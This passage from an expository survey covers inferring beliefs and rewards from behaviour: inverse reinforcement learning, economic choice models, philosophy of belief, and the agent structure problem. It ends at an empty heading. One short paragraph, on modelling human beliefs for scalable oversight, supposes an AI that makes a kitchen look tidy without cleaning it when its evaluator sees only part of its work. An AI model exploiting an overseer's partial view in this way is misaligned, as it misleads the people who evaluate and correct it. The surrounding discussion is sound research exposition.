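The top row is correct. In the row below it, the observer interprets her mistake as a preference, and so might let all her plants wilt in an attempt to help her.

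### Identifying the reward when the agent knows the dynamics

If the observer is right that the agent knows the dynamics, only *V* is left undetermined. By Cao and colleagues' count, a problem with *n* states and *k* actions has *nk* rewards, but a policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) numbers, which leaves one free number for each state. The cactus has four rewards, and her policy supplies two numbers. Some of this freedom is harmless, since adding the same constant to every reward never changes behaviour.

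The observer can remove the rest by watching the agent with the same reward in two environments, or with two discount factors. Write *T* and γ for one case and *T̃* and γ̃ for the other. Cao and colleagues call the pair "value-distinguishing" if

*w*(*s*) − γE_T[*w*(*s′*)] = *w̃*(*s*) − γ̃E_T̃[*w̃*(*s′*)] for every state and action

can hold only when *w* or *w̃* is constant. Each side of this equation is a change in reward that has no effect on behaviour in one of the two cases. The condition therefore means that no change can be invisible in both, except adding a constant, and the observer can identify the reward up to that constant.

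The cactus and the fern meet this condition. If a woman who understands both plants waters the cactus 88% of the time and the fern 99.8% of the time, she must like healthy plants and enjoy watering. A change in her patience would also reveal what she values. With γ = 0.75, a woman who wanted a wilting cactus would water it 95% of the time, but one who liked healthy plants and enjoyed watering would do so only 73% of the time. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two cases are too similar in practice, small errors in the estimated policy cause large errors in the inferred reward.

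A deadline can also help. Suppose she will give the cactus away at the end of the month and doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. Watering it in the last week can't get her a plant she wants, so if she still favours watering, she must enjoy it. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the deadline can identify a reward that stays the same over time, if the agent can reach every state and its actions lead to sufficiently varied futures. The observer must also know what the final state is worth to the agent.

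All these results depend on the agent knowing the dynamics. Suppose the woman believes that every plant needs water, so she waters the cactus and the fern 88% of the time each. An observer who assumes that she understands both plants will find that only one reward fits, up to a constant, and that under it she enjoys watering and doesn't care about the plants. The second environment has made the observer's answer unique, but it is still wrong. Having her read the care label first would have prevented this error if she believed the label.

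### Restrictions on reward that constrain beliefs

An observer who knows something about the reward can rule out some beliefs. The simplest restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, so that she cares about the plant but not about the act of watering. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists only if some *V* satisfies

λ log(π(*a*|*s*) / π(*a*₀|*s*)) = γ(E_T[*V*(*s′*)|*a*] − E_T[*V*(*s′*)|*a*₀])

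for every state *s* and action *a*, where *a*₀ is any fixed action used for comparison. There are usually many more equations than unknown values of *V*, so most models *T* fail.

For the cactus, the left side is 2, the logarithm of her odds of watering. The right side is γ, times the difference she thinks watering makes to the chance of a healthy plant, times how much more she values a healthy plant than a wilting one. The observer can now conclude that she thinks watering makes a difference, but not whether she thinks it helps and wants a healthy plant, or thinks it harms and wants a wilting one. The observer also can't tell how large she thinks the effect is. If she thinks watering raises the chance of a healthy plant from 25% to 75%, instead of from zero to 100%, her behaviour is still explained if a healthy plant is worth 8 units to her instead of 4. As with the umbrella, her behaviour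 reveals only a product of belief and desire.

The observer does learn the ratio between the effects the agent expects her actions to have. Suppose the agent waters a wilting cactus 88% of the time and a healthy one 73% of the time. Her log odds of watering are about 2 and 1, so she must believe that watering makes about twice as much difference to a wilting cactus as to a healthy one, however much she cares about the plants.

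To recover more than ratios, the observer needs to know the reward itself, as when extracting transition probabilities from known goals. For example, Rawat and Rust report that Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of their serve affects their chance of winning a game. Anderson and colleagues could treat the reward as known because a server presumably wants to win the game and gains nothing from losing. They also restricted the mathematical form of the beliefs.

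### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists studied this problem before most computer scientists did, calling it dynamic discrete choice. In their models, the agent always takes the action that is best for her, but she knows things the economist can't see, such as how tired she is. If these hidden influences follow an extreme value distribution, her choices have the same probabilities as those of the agent that sometimes takes worse actions. The same formula for the reward therefore applies, with the same ambiguity, which economists had proved by the early 2000s.

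Economists usually assume rational expectations, which fixes *T*, and an "anchor action" whose reward they already know in every state, which fixes *V*. With *n* states, the anchor supplies the *n* missing numbers. Rawat and Rust stress that the anchor assumption is "far from innocuous". Suppose an economist assumes that leaving the cactus dry is worth zero whatever state the plant is in. This rules out any pleasure the agent gets from a healthy plant in weeks when she doesn't water it, so the economist will conclude that she enjoys watering for its own sake.

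An anchor is more plausible when people can quit. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied readers who pay for serialized fiction. They assumed that a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, and used this assumption to separate how much readers enjoy the current episode from how much they look forward to later ones.

Some predictions don't depend on finding the right reward. If the woman with the cactus got a bonus worth 1 unit for each week she left it dry, the prediction in all four rows of the table would change from watering it 88% of the time to 73%, because the bonus adds the same amount to the same action in every row. Economists often want to predict the effects of changes in prices or taxes. For example, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) predicted what would happen if Denmark cut its tax on new cars, although the tax had hardly varied in the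 past. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) proved that economists can identify some predictions of this general kind even when they can't identify the reward, but others depend on the assumptions they make.

Predictions about new dynamics are less reliable. Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged robot by two methods and then disabled two of its legs. The robot failed completely with the method whose learned reward depended on the original dynamics, but it developed a new way to crawl with the method designed to separate reward from dynamics. The guarantee for the second method holds only if the environment is deterministic, the reward depends only on the state, and the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics are true.

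### Any reward fits any behaviour

So far we have assumed that the agent does roughly what is best according to its own beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes her false beliefs, biases and memory limits. They also assume that the observer knows the environment and her whole policy, so further observation can add nothing.

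For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof of this theorem takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. A policy alone therefore rules out no reward. An observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf also can't guarantee low regret, because whatever the observer does, there is a reward for which the regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

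It is tempting to reply that we should choose the simplest explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe some very simple pairs of planner and reward that no one would accept. If a woman always waters her cactus, these would all fit:

- She wants nothing, and her planner always tells her to water it.
- She wants only to do whatever she is doing at that moment, and she does what she wants.
- She wants to do anything except what she is doing, and she always does what she wants least.

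They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can compute the policy from any pair that fits it by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the strange pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

The intended pair is probably more complex, since it has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Her policy specifies what she would pay in each case, but not how much of that is bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong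 and Mindermann present the claim that the intended pair is more complex as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in the argument. The rest of the argument assumes a computer language in which the basic operations are short. Without that assumption, one could design a language that gives the intended pair the shortest description.

They also have an argument that doesn't need the conjecture. If a planner and a reward together produce the observed policy, then so does the pair made by reversing the reward and also reversing the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The new pair is longer by only two minus signs, so even if the intended pair were the simplest, a pair with exactly the opposite values would be almost as simple.

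More environments don't help with this. The care label and the fern separated the rows of the table only because each row assumed that the woman pursues what she wants. Someone who wanted her plants to wilt but always did what she thought would prevent it would respond to the label and the fern exactly as the real woman does.

### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which every explanation is plausible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold, which will end the hand. With the cards on the table she has a full house, kings and tens, and she can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could hold. But Bob has been playing very confidently.

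Alice may want to win money. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. She may judge his hand by the odds or by his manner:

| | She goes by the odds and expects to win | She goes by Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| She wants money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

If she calls, either she wants money and trusts the odds, or she wants Bob to win and trusts his confidence. As with state-dependent utility, a difference in desire offsets a difference in belief, so both explanations fit the same action, but here both are ordinary. Asking her may not help, since people have reasons to mislead others about both poker and attraction.

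We could watch Alice on another occasion, when she knows Bob's cards. If she then calls with the better hand, she probably wants money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually work with a person, but point out that it relies on assumptions about people, such as that Alice wants the same thing on both occasions and is trying to get it. They also imagine reading the algorithm she uses. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A reader could tell from either program what she wants, but only if they knew what its variables stood for.

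### When the observer knows some of the goals

One way around the theorem is to watch people pursue goals that the observer has given them. If their behaviour changes with the goal, their planner can't be one that ignores the reward, and if they try to reach each goal, it can't be one that pursues the opposite. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) builds on this idea by learning how rewards lead to behaviour in cases where the rewards are known, then using that to infer unknown rewards.

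An early experiment used known goals to recover false beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) simulated a user who moves around a grid of 49 squares with four buttons. The buttons don't do what the user thinks; "left" might move the user down, for example. Each square is the target in one of 49 tasks, and the algorithm saw 1,000 attempts at each task it trained on. It looked for a single model of the buttons that would make the user's choices nearly optimal in all the tasks.

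The observer needs to see more than one task, because with only one it can explain any action by supposing that the user expects it to lead straight to the target. That belief can't explain the user's actions when the target moves. Reddy and colleagues found that the recovered model became more accurate as they added tasks. With this model, standard inverse reinforcement learning could infer rewards that it got wrong when it assumed that the user knew what the buttons really did. They also tried estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time, without known goals, which worked better than chance but much worse than their main method.

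They then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person made five attempts at each of nine landing sites. The algorithm searched 100 randomly chosen settings of the game's physics for those under which the players' actions would have made the most sense. Its results indicated that people played as if the game were slower than it was.

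Reddy and colleagues used this model to help the players. A computer worked out where each player expected an action to take the spacecraft, and chose the action that would really take it there. Players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that their intended actions were carried out, and the average rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

It is less clear that the players believed the game was slow. The evidence is that the help worked, since nobody knows what the players really believed. But the help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would make the game easier for anyone with slow reactions, even someone who knew how fast it was. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one is too demanding. The recovered model is an as-if belief that predicts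 behaviour well enough to be useful.

Medicine is another setting where goals are easier to specify than dynamics. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024) takes the reward as given and uses doctors' nearly optimal decisions to learn how patients respond to treatment. An extension that also learns the reward performs about as well as the original, unlike the joint method in the grid. But this work learns the true dynamics, and the observer can see what happened to each patient. The transitions that a person expects can't be observed in this way.

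### Sharing rewards or errors across people

People with different false beliefs may still want the same things. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies how simulated people choose between short records of events, rather than how they act. Each person judges a record by adding its rewards to the value of its final state, and false beliefs affect only the value of that state. For example, one record shows a healthy cactus and then a wilting one, while another shows a wilting cactus throughout. Both end in the same state, so the choice between them depends only on how much the person likes a healthy plant. The method recovered the same reward from two simulated people who shared goals but made different choices because their beliefs differed.

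This new kind of data avoids much of the problem, but the observer still has to know how people score the records. Someone who judged them only by how competent the gardener looked would give misleading answers.

Other methods assume a particular form of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) assumes that everyone shares a true reward but each person acts on a slightly distorted version of it. The method estimates the size of each person's distortion and so gives more weight to experts. But if we add some amount to the true reward and subtract it from everyone's distortion, the behaviour stays the same. The observer therefore has to assume something about the distortions, such as that they average to zero across people. That assumption would fail if most people shared the same mistaken belief, such as that cacti need a lot of water.

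*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models people who overlook things. Someone teaching a robot to carry a cup may concentrate on keeping it upright and forget how close it passes to a laptop. The robot asks for further demonstrations that focus on what the person seems to have neglected. The method assumes that only the person's attention, not the reward, changes between the two sets of demonstrations. Under this assumption, the robot can detect what the person overlooked, as long as it asks about the right thing.

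More data won't correct a wrong assumption about the form of a demonstrator's errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective, or who chooses more or less randomly than the learner assumes. The learner converges on a nearby reward that explains the demonstrations, and further demonstrations don't remove the remaining bias. When the mistake is small, this may not matter much, since the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator's own would. The woman's mistake about the cactus matters more, because the reward that explains her behavior can be the reverse of her own.

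### Inferring both at once in foraging

Neuroscientists would like to know what an animal believes while it searches for food, but they can't choose what it values. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tried to infer beliefs and values together. Their method assumes that the animal acts almost optimally given its own model of the task, and that this model has the right structure and can be wrong only in its parameters.

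They tested it on a simulated animal with two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether it is there. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. In box 1, food appeared with a chance of 0.15 per step and disappeared with a chance of 0.05, but the animal believed these chances were 0.2 and 0.1. It had similar false beliefs about box 2 and slightly overestimated how informative the lights were. Its rewards were 1 for food, −0.3 for pressing the button, −0.2 for each move and 0.2 for resting in the middle.

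The method used 5,000 steps of behaviour to recover numbers close to the animal's beliefs and costs, but its errors were systematic. In the recovered model, food appeared more often and disappeared less often than the animal believed, which would make pressing the button more attractive. A higher cost of pressing offset this. Wu and colleagues then simulated a second animal with the recovered numbers. It pressed, travelled and rested about as often as the original, although its beliefs and costs were different.

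They expect more data to reduce the errors. This is plausible because the assumptions leave only a few unknown numbers, and changing one cost can't have the same effect on behavior as every change in belief. But they gave the method the correct structure of the task and tested it on an animal that satisfied all its assumptions. The experiment shows that the method can work under those assumptions, but it doesn't show that real animals satisfy them.

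Later experiments with monkeys suggest how hard that is to establish. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* reports that monkeys divided their presses between two boxes roughly in line with the food they could get from each, a pattern known as matching. An animal could produce this pattern by predicting when food would be available. It could also do so by switching boxes after too many unrewarded presses, which requires no model of how food appears. *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, from 2026, uses a task much closer to the simulated one, with food that appears at random and cues of varying reliability. The monkeys' presses came to match the quality of the boxes only gradually during each session, so an observer who fits one fixed set of beliefs to a whole session would miss what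 the animals were learning.

### Normative assumptions

People infer each other's beliefs and desires all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. Someone who sees the woman water her cactus will assume she doesn't know much about cacti, because few people buy a plant wanting it to wilt.

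Psychologists can write such assumptions as prior probabilities. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models an observer who multiplies the prior probability of every combination of goal and belief by the probability that the combination would lead to the observed actions. (The paper's own calculations assume that the agent knows the environment, so the observer has to infer only the goal and the state of the environment.) As with the two models of the freight planner's route, however long the observer watches the woman water her cactus, the relative probability of ignorance of cacti and a wish to see them wilt will not change.

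Knowing someone's beliefs doesn't always reveal her values either. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who evaluates an AI system but sees only part of what it does. Even if we know exactly what she would believe after everything she might see, her evaluations can leave some ambiguity about what she values. For example, if she always believes that a tidy kitchen is also clean, we can't tell from her ratings which of the two she cares about. This ambiguity matters when the AI can make a kitchen tidy without cleaning it.

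### The cost of a wrong prior in bargaining

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) shows how a wrong prior can cause a negotiation to fail. The example is again the ultimatum game, but now the observer wants to understand the responder, the player who receives the offers. She has often rejected offers of less than 20% of the money. She may resent unfair treatment, or she may expect to play again and want a reputation for refusing bad deals.

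Write *F* for how much she dislikes an unfair offer and *I* for how much she expects to gain in future by rejecting one, both as shares of the money. Clifton counts any offer below 40% as unfair. She accepts an unfair offer only if it is larger than *F* + *I*, so her past decisions reveal the sum and nothing else. Clifton compares two possibilities:

| | *F* | *I* | Smallest offer she accepts if they may play again | Smallest offer she accepts if they will never play again |
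|---|---|---|---|---|
| She mainly resents unfairness | 0.15 | 0.05 | Just over 20% | Just over 15% |
| She mainly wants a reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | Just over 20% | Just over 5% |

Now a proposer has to make her an offer, and both know they will never play again, so only *F* matters. Suppose she mainly resents unfairness, but the proposer started out 90% sure that she mainly wanted a reputation. Watching any number of past games can't change this figure. An offer of just over 5% seems to have a 90% chance of leaving the proposer with 95% of the money, or 85.5% on average. An offer of just over 15% is certain to leave 85%. The proposer therefore makes the lower offer, she rejects it, and neither gets anything.

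A proposer who gave the two explanations equal chances would have offered just over 15%, and Alice would have accepted. The lower offer is better only for a proposer who is more than about 89.5% sure that she wants a reputation. The proposer in this example gave up a certain 85% of the money for an expected gain of half a percentage point. Clifton expects such problems to be worse between strategic agents than in ordinary inference about preferences, because each may have to model what the others believe about it, and because some, like Alice, have a reason to hide what they want. Clifton suggests choosing priors carefully and considering all the explanations that fit.

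## Whether a belief fitted to behaviour is one the agent holds

Suppose an observer has overcome all these problems. They have a woman's full ranking of acts, they know that a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather, and the only probability of rain that fits her ranking is 25%. The observer has identified her as-if belief, but philosophers disagree about whether this shows that she really gives rain a 25% chance.

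### From a representation to a belief

Some decision theorists have argued that representation theorems such as Savage's reveal a person's real beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, attack this argument, which needs three premises:

1. Her preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms.
2. If they do, exactly one probability function, paired with a utility function, represents her as maximising expected utility.
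3. If exactly one probability function represents her in this way, it describes her actual degrees of belief.

Savage proved the second premise for his own axioms. The first is often false of real people. Many would rather have $1 million for certain than a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, and no utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility. Experimenters have repeatedly found this pattern, known as the Allais paradox.

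Meacham and Weisberg focus on the third premise, which they call Representation Accuracy, a term from the philosopher David Christensen. We could represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, though it contains no teller. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, then replaces his beliefs and utilities with those of his enemy Moriarty but keeps all his old preferences. An observer who applied the theorem would still attribute Holmes's old beliefs to him.

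### Zynda's rival belief function

Savage's probabilities are unique only among probability functions that combine with utilities by the expected utility rule. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda 2000) points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if the agent decides by a different rule.

Write *p*(*E*) for the probability of an event. Zynda's alternative is

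*b*(*E*) = 9*p*(*E*) + 1,

which runs from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. For the woman in the example, *b* is 3.25 for rain and 7.75 for dry weather. These add up to 11, although *b* for "rain or dry weather" is only 10, so *b* is not a probability function even if we divide it by 10.

An agent with these degrees of belief can't simply multiply them by utilities and add up the results. For each event on which a bet pays a different prize, she multiplies the prize's utility by *b* and then subtracts that utility once:

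Σ (*b*(*E*) × *u* − *u*).

Since *b* − 1 is 9*p*, the total is always nine times the expected utility. If each dollar is worth 1 unit, these are the values of some bets:

| Bet | Expected utility, using *p* | Value under Zynda's rule, using *b* |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if dry | 0.75 × 100 = 75 | 7.75 × 100 − 100 = 675 |
| $250 if it rains | 0.25 × 250 = 62.5 | 3.25 × 250 − 250 = 562.5 |
| $300 if it rains | 0.25 × 300 = 75 | 3.25 × 300 − 300 = 675 |
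| $100 in any weather | 1 × 100 = 100 | 10 × 100 − 100 = 900 |

The two agents rank every bet the same way. Their utilities are the same in both columns, so a difference in the rule that turns beliefs and desires into choices must offset the difference in belief. Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants therefore can't tell from her choices whether her degrees of belief are *p* or *b*.

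### Different minds or different units

Zynda concludes that anyone who replies that *b* is just *p* in other units, as Fahrenheit is Celsius in other units, should treat as real only what all the rival functions have in common. On Zynda's account, they share only the order in which they rank events.

Meacham and Weisberg object that it isn't enough to rank propositions by how likely an agent thinks they are. From a ranking alone, we couldn't say that she thinks dry weather much more likely than rain, or that she is more confident of rain than her neighbour is. Psychologists need such comparisons. For example, people decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on a certain politician being an alien, but they have to think when the choice is between two politicians, partly because the gap between their degrees of belief is smaller.

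Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, accepts that *b* is a change of units but denies that this leaves only an order. Suppose we lay a 2-metre plank end to end with a 3-metre one. We could record each length as 10 to the power of the number of metres, and then calculate the combined length by multiplying 100 by 1,000 instead of adding 2 and 3. The planks' lengths combine in the same way whichever scale we use, even though only one of the scales represents this by addition.

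Elliott tests whether we can convert one account into the other number by number. Each degree of belief must always convert to the same new number, as must each utility, and the two conversions must be independent. Zynda's function passes because it always converts 0.25 to 3.25 and leaves the utilities unchanged. The woman who believes 50/50 and values money three times as much on dry days fails. To turn the 25/75 account into hers, we would have to convert both 25% and 75% to 50%, and give the same $100 one utility in the sun and another in the rain. So she and the woman who believes 25/75 have different minds, although they make the same bets.

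Attitudes to risk provide another rival that fails the test on its usual interpretation. Suppose a man gives rain a 10% chance, but when he evaluates bets he treats a 10% chance as if it were 25% and a 90% chance as if it were 75%. He bets on the weather exactly as the woman does, although she gives rain a 25% chance and evaluates bets without adjusting the probabilities. (To match her on bets about a finely divided wheel as well, he would need distorted beliefs about the wheel, and these would no longer add up like probabilities.) Theories that allow for such weighting predict people's choices better than expected utility does, so this case is realistic. It is a stronger objection to Representation Accuracy than Zynda's example, which a realist about belief can accept as a change of notation.

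### Can a definition or a norm close the gap?

Meacham and Weisberg ask whether Representation Accuracy is a claim about psychology or a definition. If it is about psychology, it needs evidence, and much of the evidence is against it. Beliefs interact with fear, memory and habit as well as with preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. Many would also drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they get a special thrill from large percentage discounts. But if we count every impulse as part of utility, then utility is only whatever remains of preference after we take out belief.

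A defender can restrict the claim to people whose preferences satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that nobody has met such people, so we have no evidence about how their minds work, and many kinds of mind could produce those preferences. A defender can also say that the fitted probabilities are only roughly right, but rival theories no more detailed than expected utility give better approximations.

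If Representation Accuracy is a definition instead, it can't be false, but it isn't about the confidence we ordinarily mention when we explain what people do. It also makes it pointless to tell people that they should maximise expected utility, since anyone who had degrees of belief in the new sense would already be doing so.

Christensen proposes replacing the definition with a norm that someone more confident of dry weather than of rain ought to prefer a prize that depends on dry weather to one that depends on rain. Meacham and Weisberg show that this norm doesn't single out probabilities either, because any function that ranks events in the same order satisfies it. For example, 1/(1 − *p*) − 2 turns probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75% into about −0.67, 0 and 2.

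We can still use bets to measure an agent's beliefs if we already have reason to think that the agent has degrees of belief and maximises expected utility. A representation theorem can then let us infer those degrees of belief from the bets, much as a thermometer lets us infer temperature if we already have reason to think that mercury expands steadily as it warms. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely distinguished measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about them.

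### A coin, a table and the Weather Watchers

A robot comes to a fork in a corridor and tosses a coin to decide which way to turn. If an observer assumes that the robot wants to reach its charger, only one belief fits this behaviour, because the two turns are equally good only if the charger is equally likely to be on either side. But the robot needs no information about the corridor to toss a coin, and it would toss the coin even if it could see the charger on the left. The observer could explain that as well by adding that the robot believes what it sees is irrelevant.

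A lookup table is harder to dismiss because it can act very well. A planner that plays noughts and crosses works out what could follow each move. A table can store the right move for each of the few thousand possible positions and play identically without predicting anything. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a far larger table that stored a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. It would pass for an intelligent speaker, but Block argued that the only intelligence it showed would be that of its programmers.

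Other agents may have beliefs that never show in what they choose. Galen Strawson, in the 1994 book *Mental Reality*, describes the Weather Watchers, creatures that care a great deal about the weather, expecting rain and hoping for sun, but cannot move and have no disposition to do anything. If such creatures are possible, an agent can have beliefs even though its policy is empty. The devastated Mr Smith is a more ordinary example. His bets are the same whatever he thinks of his wife's chances, but what he thinks may strongly affect his dread on the morning of the operation.

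### Belief as successful interpretation

Some philosophers, most famously Daniel Dennett, hold that to have a belief is to be interpretable, in the right way, as having it. We take what Dennett calls the "intentional stance" towards something when we assume it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on them. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs, and how its internal workings produce the behaviour is secondary.

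This standard is stricter than representability. Dennett joked that we could interpret a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The interpretation fits the lectern's behaviour but adds no predictions, since we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move. The coin-tossing robot also fails the standard, because its supposed beliefs predict nothing that we couldn't have predicted from the coin.

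Donald Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. The interpreter must work out the speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together, and can start only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. But the interpreter needs to know more than the speaker's policy, because Davidson thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs, and that having beliefs depends partly on a creature's history. In his 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of him. The copy behaves just as Davidson would, but he denied that it has any thoughts, because it has never encountered the things its words are supposed to be about.

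David Lewis also started from interpretation, but gave the interpreter all the physical facts about a person, including what is in their head. Lewis warned that fitting behaviour is too easy, because we can take any assignment of beliefs and desires that fits and scramble it into a perverse one that fits equally well. (Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed rewards are a later example of the same difficulty.) He therefore required the right assignment to be reasonable as well, given the evidence the person has had. He also held that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, and that we identify these states by their typical causes and effects.

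### Belief as an inner cause

Realists like Elliott hold that degrees of belief exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. Elliott suggests that degrees of belief are probably patterns of connections in the brain, which we identify by their normal role in linking evidence to behaviour. Meacham and Weisberg more cautiously treat degrees of belief as a theoretical notion inherited from everyday psychology, and expect that only empirical work will show what they are, or whether they exist.

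These views give different answers about two agents with identical policies. Suppose the noughts-and-crosses planner and the table make the same move in every position. For Dennett, they have the same beliefs, because the same interpretation predicts both equally well. For Davidson, neither has beliefs, because neither speaks a language. On his view, even two speakers with the same policy could have different beliefs if their histories differed. For a realist, only the planner might have beliefs. It stores the rules in one place and uses them for every move, so an engineer who changed what counts as a win would change its play throughout the game. The engineer would have to rewrite the table row by row to get the same result. Realists can also allow that the Weather Watchers have beliefs, which is much harder for anyone who ties belief to predictable behaviour.

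Interpretivists can reply that people successfully attribute beliefs to one another without looking inside anyone's head. If we met aliens who argued, planned and apologised as we do, it would be odd to withdraw all our claims about their beliefs after finding that their brains were organised differently. Realists can answer that different materials could play the same causal role, but they then have to specify how similar the organisation must be.

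How much the disagreement matters in practice depends on which inputs "identical" covers. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, concedes that there is little interesting difference between two programs that give the same output for every conceivable input. But an observer has seen the outputs for only some inputs. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the planner can apply the new rules, while the table will keep making its old moves unless it has rows for the new game. Knowing whether an agent has a world model can therefore help us predict what it will do in situations where nobody has observed it.

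### The agent structure problem

Behaviour might make a particular inner structure very likely, even if it doesn't guarantee one. The agent structure problem is to find out whether systems that behave like agents usually have the structure of an agent too. It has been a topic in agent foundations since 2019, when Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

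Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a summary by a research group working on the problem, explains why proving or disproving the conjecture would be useful for AI safety. If it is true, people could infer a system's minimum level of agency from its performance. If it is false, there could be systems that perform reliably in many environments without being agents inside, and Dovetail expects those to be less dangerous.

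Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) describes agent structure as having three parts: a world model that the agent updates from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of the agent's values that is used to select among those results. Performance is evidence for this structure only if it extends over a wide range of environments. Someone who always keeps a hand on the left wall will get out of any maze without loops, so we can't tell from success in such mazes whether they have a map.

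Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, adds that the parts must be separate. The search process should receive a problem, return a plan, and exchange almost no other information with the rest of the system. The world model should also be a distinct component that the search process can use. Proving that a system behaves as if it had these parts isn't enough, so Wentworth excludes the good regulator theorem.

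Lookup tables are the obvious counterexample, and arguments about size are meant to exclude them. A table needs a row for every history the agent might face. If the agent receives one yes-or-no observation per step, there are about a million possible histories after 20 steps, and more than there are atoms in the observable universe after 300. A short program can respond sensibly to all of them, so Altair proposes to consider only policies whose description is no longer than that of an ideal agent.

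Harwood works out how small a table can be. Suppose an observer tests a program on 100 different inputs of a billion bits each, and the outputs are just as long. A table that spelled everything out would take up at least 200 billion bits. It could instead use a short code for each of the 200 strings, but the codes alone would need about 1,500 bits. In general, a table that covers *M* tests, with no string occurring twice, needs at least

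2*M* × log₂(2*M*) bits.

If the observer knows that the program is only 10,000 bits long, 502 correct answers are enough to show that it is not a table. (The true minimum is lower still, because the bound leaves out the instructions for decoding the strings and searching the table.)

But the observer has to know the program's length, which is a fact about its internals. No finite number of tests can exclude a lookup table of unlimited size. Even a program that isn't a table may not be a planner, since it might follow a simple rule like the one for mazes, or calculate part of the answer and look up the rest. In a small enough world, simplicity can even favour the table. Harwood notes that when a program has to handle only a few inputs, storing the answers may take less space than working them out.

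Nayebi requires an agent's memory to separate histories that call for different predictions, which comes somewhat closer to requiring beliefs. But a table that looks up the agent's entire history meets this requirement without making any predictions, because it separates every history from every other.

Altair would like a formula for the least agent structure a policy could have, given the policy's length, how long it has run and how far its performance falls short of the ideal. In 2024 this was not yet a conjecture, because the terms had no precise definitions. Altair acknowledges that this minimum could be zero, if some policies perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure.

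Short programs that act like agents may also mix their world model and planning together. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes a program that begins with a rough plan, generates some temporary world models that fit its evidence, adjusts the plan to do better in them, and repeats this with new models. It eventually reaches the same plan as an agent that first works out how probable each world model is and then plans. It generally needs more computation, so a theorem might still show that the most efficient agents keep their world model separate. But this program never stores an overall view of the world that someone could find by searching its memory.

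## What value estimates, internal activity and reports add to behaviour

A planner and a lookup table can make the same moves in every position of noughts and crosses, so an observer needs other evidence to tell them apart. With AI systems, researchers can often get that evidence by reading an agent's estimates of how good each action is, by examining and altering the activity inside its neural network, or, if it uses language, by asking it what it believes.

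### Value estimates

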